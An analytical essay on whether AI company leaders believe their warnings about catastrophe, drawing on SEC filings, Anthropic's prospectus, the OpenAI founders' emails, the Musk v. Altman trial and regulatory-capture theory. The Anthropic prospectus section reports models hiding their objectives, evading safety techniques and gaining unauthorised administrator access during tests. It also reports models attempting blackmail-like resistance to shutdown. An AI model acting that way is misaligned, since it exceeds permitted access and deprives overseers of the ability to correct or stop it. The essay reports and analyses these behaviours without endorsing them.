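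None of the 50 companies disclosed anything about "dangerous AI capabilities". The classification the researchers borrowed defines these as abilities that could help an AI system cause mass harm, such as developing weapons, deceiving people or copying itself. The finding is direct evidence about the abilities that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised to test for, but only indirect evidence about loss of control, because the category covers what a system could do and not whether people would lose control of it.

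The researchers also found nothing on job losses caused by AI. Microsoft had listed employment among the issues that might make its AI controversial, so the researchers evidently didn't count a risk as disclosed when a company only named it in a list. They might also have discounted a passing reference to dangerous abilities.

When the large technology companies did mention harm to society, they often attributed it to someone else. Meta warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who used AI technologies. This was a reasonable warning to investors, because Meta lets anyone download its models, but it was about what other people might do. Meta described the risks of its own work more vaguely: "There are significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI".

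Companies outside the technology industry more often admitted that AI systems have technical limits. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, wrote that people often cannot see how an AI system turns inputs into outputs, and that neither the fund's manager nor the businesses the fund owns could fully check the process. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said much the same on television in 2023, when he called these models a "black box". A fund that only uses AI risks little by saying this, whereas Google would be describing a flaw in its own product.

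### One danger in two Google documents

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 included a threshold for models that could run copies of themselves on rented computers. In its 10-K for the same year, Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, told investors that its AI tools might have unintended effects on human rights, privacy or employment, which could lead to lawsuits, stricter regulation and damage to its reputation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no disclosure of a dangerous capability in the filings they read from the ten largest technology companies, including Alphabet.

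DeepMind had said that it would halt a model's release or development, or add other precautions, if the model could copy itself and adequate safeguards were not ready. A halt would delay a product and lose customers to OpenAI, which are ordinary business risks of the kind that companies list in a 10-K. Even an investor who thought that talk of catastrophe was absurd might have wanted to know that Google was prepared to withhold its best model over such concerns.

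A lawyer could reasonably have decided that a halt was too unlikely to mention in Alphabet's 10-K. DeepMind had written that the severe risks were beyond the reach of existing models, and it did not plan to have the framework fully working until early 2025. The case for leaving it out later weakened. DeepMind added deceptive alignment to the framework in February 2025, the same month that Alphabet filed the 10-K, and in September 2026 Google withheld a flagship model from the public.

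### Why the filings left catastrophe out

#### Materiality

Companies have to disclose only what is material. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court said in a 1988 case about merger talks, *Basic v. Levinson*, that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its size. A rough version of the test multiplies the two:

expected loss = probability × size of the loss

Alphabet was worth more than $2 trillion at the end of 2024 and earned about $100 billion that year. If an AI disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out the company in the following year, the expected loss would be about $2 billion, or 2% of annual profit. Many accountants would once have ignored an amount that small. At a 1 in 100 chance, the expected loss would be about $20 billion, which is too large to ignore. Whether the expected loss is large enough to matter therefore depends almost entirely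 on the probability, which nobody can reliably estimate.

The risk of extinction also fits badly into a test based on what matters to investors' decisions. Selling Alphabet's shares and buying a supermarket's would not protect an investor from AI that kills everyone, so the risk might matter enormously to the investor as a person without affecting the choice between the two. The SEC also discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any business.

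These arguments work for extinction but not for smaller disasters. If Google's model helped someone attack a power grid, Alphabet would face lawsuits and new laws that the supermarket would not. Companies also disclose unlikely events. Microsoft has for years told investors that it has major operations in earthquake zones. Earthquake risk is easier to estimate than AI risk because geologists have records of past earthquakes, but the example shows that a company will disclose a rare catastrophe when the subject is familiar and not embarrassing to admit.

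#### Fear of liability

A specific warning can become evidence against the company that wrote it. If Alphabet had told investors in its 10-K that its models might soon copy themselves, and one later did and caused harm, the victims' lawyers would quote the filing to show that the company knew of the risk.

This fear doesn't explain much in Google's case, because DeepMind had already described the danger on its public website, where lawyers could find it. Lawsuits over how companies describe AI were also still rare. Bloomberg Government reported that the SEC had brought 23 AI-related cases in federal court since 2000, most of them over promotional schemes or share offerings that never took place. Only three involved listed companies, all of them small. The SEC was mainly pursuing people who exaggerated what their AI could do, so a company that played down the dangers of AI had less reason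 to fear a lawsuit.

A 1995 law, which Microsoft cites at the start of its 10-Ks, gives companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts if they include meaningful warnings. A company that predicts large profits from AI therefore has a legal reason to mention whatever might prevent them.

Vague warnings give companies some legal protection without obliging them to describe a disaster, which may be the main reason so many companies use them. If one of Microsoft's AI products caused a disaster, its lawyers could cite the company's warning about "unintended consequences" and argue that shareholders had known of the risk. They might lose, because courts expect warnings to be specific.

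#### Boilerplate

Lawyers drafting these documents usually start from the previous year's text and read other companies' filings. Microsoft wrote that "AI algorithms may be flawed" in 2018 and repeated the statement word for word in 2022. Such boilerplate changes slowly, so a danger that companies began to discuss in 2023 might take some years to reach their filings.

But Microsoft did change its text when it had a new concern. It added mentions of AI-generated content within nine months of ChatGPT's release, and of agents and AI companions by 2026. Habit can explain why old sentences survived, but not why the company mentioned users becoming too attached to a chatbot and didn't mention a system that its operators can't stop.

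#### Disbelief

The executives responsible for these filings may have thought the danger remote. Neither Pichai nor Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who certify their companies' 10-Ks, signed the extinction statement. The signatories at their companies were scientists and technical managers, who don't certify SEC filings. If so, the filings and the statement each accurately reflected the beliefs of the people responsible for them.

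However, both chief executives had taken the danger somewhat seriously in interviews. Nadella said runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and Pichai said that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. The most likely explanation seems to be that they thought the danger possible but too distant to belong in a report about the coming year, and that vague language was legally convenient. This became easier to judge in 2026, when a company whose chief executive openly feared catastrophe had to write risk factors.

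### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. The public version appeared on 26 October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX's prospectus that year, which also covered Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had used 38 of its more than 250 pages for risk factors.

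The length of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus attracted a lot of attention but is weak evidence of anything. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counted 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's 2012 prospectus. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had used 50,400. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Many of Anthropic's pages dealt with computing costs, its dependence on a few customers and its dispute with the Pentagon.

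Anthropic's statements about AI itself were much more unusual. It told investors of concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that this concern also existed within its own organisation. Anthropic also wrote that its AI might "behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026).

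Anthropic explained how it might lose control of its own models. They write a large share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including research on safety. A misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of its successors, and Anthropic might end up with models "operating outside of our intended controls". The company added that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure whether they were aligned.

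It also reported past incidents. Mills writes that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to avoid oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down.

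Anthropic addressed materiality by linking each danger to its finances. Nolan reports that it warned a catastrophe might cost more than any insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Ortutay also quotes its warning that a serious accident with another company's AI could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic too. Alphabet and Microsoft could have given either warning in 2024 without taking a position on human extinction.

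Anthropic had stronger legal reasons to disclose risks than a company filing an annual report on Form 10-K does. Someone who buys shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false or incomplete registration statement, such as a Form S-1, without proving that anyone meant to deceive. The directors, the officers who sign the statement and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they can show that they checked it properly. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the legal protection it gave forecasts in 1995. A lawyer preparing an S-1 will therefore usually prefer to include a risk when in doubt.

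Anthropic's own staff had also made it difficult for the company to stay silent about the risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that a researcher resigned in September, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in public. According to the website The State of AI, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within the decade, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Given these public estimates, Anthropic could hardly have argued that the risk was too small to be material.

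The State of AI argued that existential risk had until then been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from its competitors and had few downsides. Discussing it in a prospectus is riskier, since investors can sue over what the document says and may pay less for the shares. Anthropic still told investors roughly what it had told the public since 2023, which is evidence, though not decisive, that the warnings were more than publicity. A frightening risk factor also fits Anthropic's brand, since the founders' letter in the same document presents the company as the one that exists to avoid AI's dangers, and Ortutay notes that it courts business customers by stressing safety.

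Anthropic's prospectus is stronger evidence against the prediction that legal pressure makes companies sound alike. Anthropic depends on Microsoft and other customers for much of its revenue, and Microsoft's 10-K covers AI developed by other companies as well as its own. In July 2026, Microsoft told its shareholders that autonomous agents might need human oversight. In October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that such systems might act "at scale without human intervention" and that it could become harder to tell whether they were safe. Both companies had good lawyers and answered to the same regulator. The rules for a first share sale explain some of the difference, but not why Microsoft had left the subject out for three years after its chief technology officer signed a statement about extinction.

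## What company leaders said in private

Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever planned OpenAI in emails and texts that they had little reason to expect the public to read. Unlike an annual report or a prospectus, these messages did not go through legal review. Most of them became public because Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit mission.

OpenAI (2024) responded that March by publishing some of the emails itself. Many more came out in November through Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI (2024) published a second batch in December. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the web forum LessWrong, puts these messages in order. More messages came out through a trial in 2026.

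Each side released what helped its case. In its March post, OpenAI quoted Musk's advice to announce $1 billion of funding "to avoid sounding hopeless" but left out his next words, "This is real." It did publish the full emails alongside the post. A LessWrong commenter noticed that one sentence in an important 2017 email reads differently in the court exhibit and on OpenAI's website, though the difference hardly affects the meaning.

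### Altman's proposal to Musk

On 25 May 2015, three months after his blog post about the threat from superhuman machines, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if it worked. He added that the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

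Altman asked in the email whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, which people don't usually ask about something they think is harmless. The email is therefore evidence against the idea that he invented the danger for the public. But he did not say what he was afraid of, and he was also making a sales pitch to Elon Musk, who was very rich and had been warning about AI since 2014.

In June Altman sent a fuller plan, in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". He and Musk had also discussed a public letter calling for regulation. Altman wanted to release it only after the laboratory existed, with a message that starting the laboratory had made him think about what constraints the world needed, although he had already argued for regulation on his blog months earlier. He was planning the letter's timing and presentation for effect, though he may well have believed what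 it said.

That autumn he proposed limits on the laboratory itself. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October email suggesting a "Safety Board" that would act as a "second key" before anything dangerous was released. In November he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity".

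These proposals are better evidence of what Altman believed than general expressions of concern, because they would have restricted his own laboratory. OpenAI's founding announcement did not mention them, which would be odd if he had made them for publicity. However, he also had reason to satisfy Musk, a donor, who had answered the October email by calling governance "critical" and saying he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

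### Writing the founding announcement

In November 2015 Musk told Altman privately that if he really believed AI was potentially the "biggest near-term existential threat", "action should follow belief", even if it meant less time for his other companies. In the same exchange he wanted a name for the laboratory that "doesn't sound too ominous".

OpenAI's founders discussed their public message at length. Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement and wrote that it mostly needed to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wanted to reach the general public too, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us". Three days before the launch, he rewrote the opening and told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

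Musk and Altman each wrote a version of the announcement's opening, and neither mentioned catastrophe or safety. Both promised to spread AI widely and keep its power from being concentrated in a few hands, and Musk admitted that the pay would be low. The published announcement added only a mild warning.

In 2015 the founders sounded more alarmed in private than in public. If they had talked about danger to recruit staff, the reverse should have been true. They did choose their words to attract staff, as the recruiting explanation predicts, but they thought researchers would respond to idealism and independence, not to fear. This evidence is less relevant to 2023, when OpenAI used a warning about human extinction to advertise jobs.

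Idealism helped OpenAI compete for staff with companies that could pay more. On OpenAI's launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He reported that the new staff felt great and said DeepMind's offers did not have "'do the right thing' on their side". In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that "the moral high ground" was OpenAI's biggest tool. Brockman may have believed that OpenAI deserved that reputation while also seeing its practical value.

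### Openness as a way to recruit

In January 2016 Musk forwarded his OpenAI colleagues a complaint about their promise to share their research. Early releases of the complaint hid the writer's name, but The Verge's list of trial exhibits identifies him as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis wrote that releasing AI openly would not magically solve the safety problem, and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous".

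His email shows that he was raising the dangers of AI in private more than seven years before he signed the extinction statement. He was also writing to a new competitor that was trying to hire the same people as his company, and its openness was part of its appeal to them.

Sutskever answered within the hour. He said the critics were worried about a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in an AI's abilities. If that happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computers to build the unsafe kind. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium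 term for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the message.

Weeks earlier, OpenAI had publicly presented openness as a matter of principle. Sutskever's remark is the clearest evidence in these emails that its leaders also valued a public commitment for its effect on hiring. When OpenAI quoted this email against Musk in 2024, it left out the bracketed words. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* printed the whole sentence from the copy OpenAI had released.

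The same email also gives some evidence against a suspicion many researchers had in 2019, that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Sutskever had written three years earlier that he expected safety to require more secrecy. OpenAI did not entirely hide this view. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that it might eventually be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", though he did not mention recruitment.

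According to Brockman, Google was also thinking about how the public saw openness. In May 2016 he told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would "build a public narrative that it's wrong to have any closed-source AI". Brockman planned to reassure them that he didn't object to companies keeping their work private.

### Who would control AGI

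By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that building AGI would cost billions of dollars, and they negotiated over turning it into a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control and the job of chief executive. He said his control would fade as the board grew to perhaps 16 people, "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

Brockman and Sutskever were uneasy, and in August they talked to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk. She wrote in her notes that their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

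On 20 September the two men sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". Musk ended the talks within minutes. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

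The exchange is strong evidence that the founders took AGI seriously, since people don't usually argue about who will control something they think is imaginary. But the danger they described was misuse, in which a person uses an obedient AGI to rule everyone else, while Altman's 2015 post was about a machine no one controlled. Fear of DeepMind also gave each founder a reason to want control of AGI himself. In February 2018 Zilis texted Musk that there was a "very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down".

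Brockman and Sutskever also had money at stake. In "Honest Thoughts" they offered to give up their shares to keep Musk, and admitted that the prospect of financial gain had kept them from objecting to his control sooner. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry in Brockman's personal notes from the same month, in which he called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

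A person's private notes are probably the most candid evidence, because he has nobody to persuade. Brockman's notes mention independence and money together. The judge in Musk's lawsuit quoted them when she sent the case to trial, but she also said people could read them in different ways, some perhaps innocent, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026). The notes are relevant to what Brockman wanted from the company, but they do not show that he doubted the danger of AI.

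### Forecasts for a funder

Private messages can be promotional too. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a memo arguing that faster hardware would soon transform AI. He predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, but it was not. He also thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI".

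Sutskever then listed what OpenAI needed to build "safe AGI": the best results in the field every year, over eight times as many chips, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The list did not include safety research. He added that most of this would take a great deal of money. He may have believed the forecast completely, but he was sending it to OpenAI's largest donor.

In January 2018, Musk told the founders that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" compared with Google. Brockman claimed in his reply that OpenAI was on course for "solving safety (at least in broad strokes) in the next three years". OpenAI's Superalignment announcement in 2023 was far less hopeful. If Brockman meant what he wrote, OpenAI's leaders became more worried as they learned more, which would suggest that their public statements changed because their views did. If he was trying to keep Musk as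 a funder, his private email was less candid than the company's later public warning.

There is a little evidence that progress changed minds inside OpenAI. In April 2018, after talking with Altman, Zilis told Musk that the company's software was improving so fast at the video game Dota 2 that staff were apparently starting to worry AGI would come sooner than they had thought. The report is third-hand, but nobody in the chain had an obvious reason to make it up.

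### What the trial added

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

Musk sounded just as alarmed in his private messages in 2023. That February, Altman texted him that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake", Fortune reports. According to OpenAI, Musk started xAI the following month. His fear seems to have been consistent in public and private for years, but it did not stop him from building AI.

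Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury the co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died, and that Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". The emails from 2017 confirm that the other co-founders worried about Musk's control, but they don't confirm the remark about his children. Altman was recalling a conversation from nearly nine years earlier, in a case in which Musk wanted him removed from his job.

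Both men's honesty was in dispute throughout the trial. Former board members testified that they dismissed Altman in 2023 partly because they doubted his candour, and Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, said he did not always tell the truth. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

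On 18 May, the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, and Michigan Public (2026) reported her view that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. The court made no finding about whether OpenAI's founders had misled Musk or whether they believed their own warnings. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW (2026).

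### Zuckerberg and Page

No comparable collection of messages exists for the leaders of Meta and Google, so the evidence about them is mostly what other people remember. According to Obsolete's summary of *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg brought Facebook researchers, including Yann LeCun. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would "do the world harm" with their push into AI.

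If Metz is right, at least one large company saw talk of catastrophe as a threat because it might bring regulation, which is the opposite of what the regulatory capture explanation predicts. His account doesn't show that Zuckerberg secretly shared the fear, since Zuckerberg had brought a leading sceptic to the meeting and publicly called the fear hysterical two years later. Metz's sentence about lawmakers is also a journalist's description of a motive, not a quotation from Zuckerberg.

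The story about Google co-founder Larry Page relies heavily on Musk's account. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk told the court he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page said that would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk testified that this insult was "the reason OpenAI exists".

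Musk was under oath, but he had told the story many times and it supported his case that he founded OpenAI for humanity's sake. Other accounts offer some support. A *New York Times* account, which commenters quote beneath the email archive, describes the argument at a party where other guests gathered to listen. Obsolete says several independent sources attribute similar views to Page, including that superintelligent AI would be "just the next step in evolution". But Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, dates the quarrel to 2013. If that date is correct, Altman proposed the laboratory about two years later, which makes the insult a less convincing reason for founding it. None of these accounts comes from Page.

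A leader may stay silent about extinction because he thinks it impossible, or because he thinks it possible and doesn't mind. If the accounts of Page's view are accurate, one of the most powerful people at Google's parent company took seriously an outcome that Google had played down to the White House in 2016. Google's policy staff may not have shared his view or even known of it.

Published private messages are scarcest for 2023, when the companies' public warnings were strongest. The founders' emails mostly stop by 2019, and nothing similar from Anthropic has become public. The most direct testimony comes from an unnamed employee at a leading laboratory. Around 2023, Obsolete asked the employee whether the founders took extinction seriously. The employee had discussed it with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and wrote that it was usually "quite a genuine concern".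 Employees have reasons to think well of their leaders, however, and outsiders cannot check who "everyone relevant" was.

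## Regulatory capture, recruitment and publicity as explanations

A public warning about catastrophe may bring an AI company friendlier rules, better job applicants or more attention, even when its leaders sincerely fear one. Critics argue that these gains are the real reason for the warnings. The argument about friendlier rules comes from economists who studied airlines and lorries long before AI companies existed.

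### Why an industry might want regulation

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler concluded that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Many people then assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, 2023) calls this view a public-interest theory and contrasts it with private-interest theories, which assume that regulation comes from people pursuing their own advantage. Stigler's is the best-known private-interest theory.

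Stigler thought an industry might want four things from the state: money, control over who may enter the business, limits on substitute products, and fixed prices. Control over entry matters most for AI. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start in the United States since 1938.

Politicians go along with this partly because the companies that benefit from a rule notice it more than the customers who pay for it. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and earns two companies $50 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists, but very few customers will write a letter over a dollar. Dickinson expects the same imbalance in technology law, where companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He opposes new laws for AI in general and would rather have courts apply existing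 ones on fraud and negligence.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added a second group in 1983. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers had the money to help those politicians.

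The investor Marc Andreessen applied this story to AI in June 2023. In his version, the Baptists are people who truly believe AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and free software. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and later helped launch a political network that opposes state AI laws.

Yandle's Baptists were sincere, and they might have been right about the harms of alcohol, even though bootleggers profited from the laws they supported. Likewise, the fact that a company would profit from a safety rule doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, or even that the company's leaders are insincere, because a person can believe in a danger and also profit from a rule against it.

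### The charges of October 2023

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, made the best-known accusation in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Lobbyists, he said, could then use that fear to argue for licensing laws that would badly damage open-source developers.

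That month, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying heavily and attempting "regulatory capture of the AI industry". If they succeeded, he wrote, a few companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's remarks. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the idea that big companies had invented it.

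Both accusers had interests of their own. LeCun's employer released its models for anyone to download, and Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups. Having such interests doesn't make their argument or OpenAI's warnings wrong.

The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) mainly feared instead that capture in the United States would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. When discussing how companies might bring capture about, 15 of them mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers think about at all. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

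These are informed opinions from a small group, and they can't show how often industry influence changed a law. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws on news coverage of large international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the paper identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and found that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Journalists report the influence they can see, so their articles are better evidence of the variety of methods than of which ones worked.

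Ng and LeCun feared that regulatory capture would lead to too much regulation, while most of the experts feared it would lead to too little. The term covers at least three plans. A company might want licences that shut out rivals, want lawmakers to ignore the harm its products already do, or want to write voluntary rules in place of binding ones. Showing that a company had one of these plans takes different evidence in each case, and the plans partly conflict, because licensing would make rules binding.

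### Licences as a barrier to rivals

Altman's proposal to the Senate in May 2023 is the best evidence for the licensing version. The head of the leading developer asked the government to decide who could build competing products, as Stigler would have predicted. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also asked for licences that month.

A licence would also favour established firms because compliance would take a smaller share of their revenue. If the tests, lawyers and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

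OpenAI's proposed exemption for less capable models would have protected small companies only while their models stayed below the capability threshold. A start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI would have had to cross that threshold and apply for a licence, and by then OpenAI would already have had experience in getting one.

The rest of the industry does not fit the theory well. None of the five listed companies' chief executives signed the extinction statement, although the firms with the most money and lawyers should have been the most eager to warn of extinction if doing so were a way to get burdensome rules. Meta and Nvidia would probably have lost from licensing, which explains their silence. Google's position is harder to explain, because it advised the government against a "Department of AI" even though it had closed models, a huge legal department and a famous laboratory whose head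 had signed the statement.

OpenAI's later conduct is also a problem for the theory. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although that bill would have spared most small developers. A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that OpenAI wanted a federal agency that depended on its expertise, not a state attorney general with the power to sue. But by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", when free models, many of them Chinese, were a much greater threat to OpenAI's business than they had been in 2023. If OpenAI had wanted licences to hold back open models, this was a strange time to give them up. The defender's best answer is that an American licence would not have bound a Chinese developer, so by then it might have hurt OpenAI more than its competitors.

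The licensing version therefore reasonably accounts for what OpenAI and Microsoft may have wanted for some months in 2023. It doesn't explain why Altman warned about extinction in 2015, when he had no company to protect, or why most of the richest firms never joined in.

### Distraction from present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, has made the distraction charge in detail. Its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), opens *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* with a December 1953 meeting at New York's Plaza Hotel, where cigarette executives discussed the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse by exaggerating a future danger, so that today's discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information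 seem small and only the makers of AI seem able to control it.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. He writes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a pause, which none of them observed. By September, Ursula von der Leyen was quoting the extinction statement. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably did not plan this together, but saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

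Some of these claims hold up better than others. Musk started an AI company around the time he called for a pause. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the March letter, so their failure to pause wasn't hypocrisy. The White House had also considered fears of superintelligence in 2016 and set them aside, so the subject was not new to officials. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, kept its rules on uses such as hiring and marking exams and placed extra duties on the most capable general models. If the companies hoped that talk of extinction would distract the EU from bias, it did not keep those rules out of the Act. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay many of the rules on high-risk uses, but it cited competitiveness and the cost of compliance, not extinction.

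#### The argument in steps

A group of philosophers has set out the distraction argument formally. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- more hype and investment in AI
- technology executives who dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation
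- companies that steer public discussion towards future risks
- political leaders who write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear about AI and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They point out that Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud, and that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047. They also doubt that attention is fixed, since someone who starts to worry about AI may worry about more than one thing. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, but in those earlier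 debates they played risks down.

They accept that some choices are real trade-offs. For example, money a developer spends on removing racist text from its training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but they do not rule it out.

One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and a few of the paper's examples are thin. For example, it mentions that Sundar Pichai called the biased output of Google's image generator "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the generator offline. Any company would respond to a scandal, so this is little evidence of how Google tries to steer the wider debate. The paper is also about effects, so it leaves open whether a company tried to distract people and failed.

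#### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, from the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to search the results afterwards for a pattern. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or stressed its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about different dangers.

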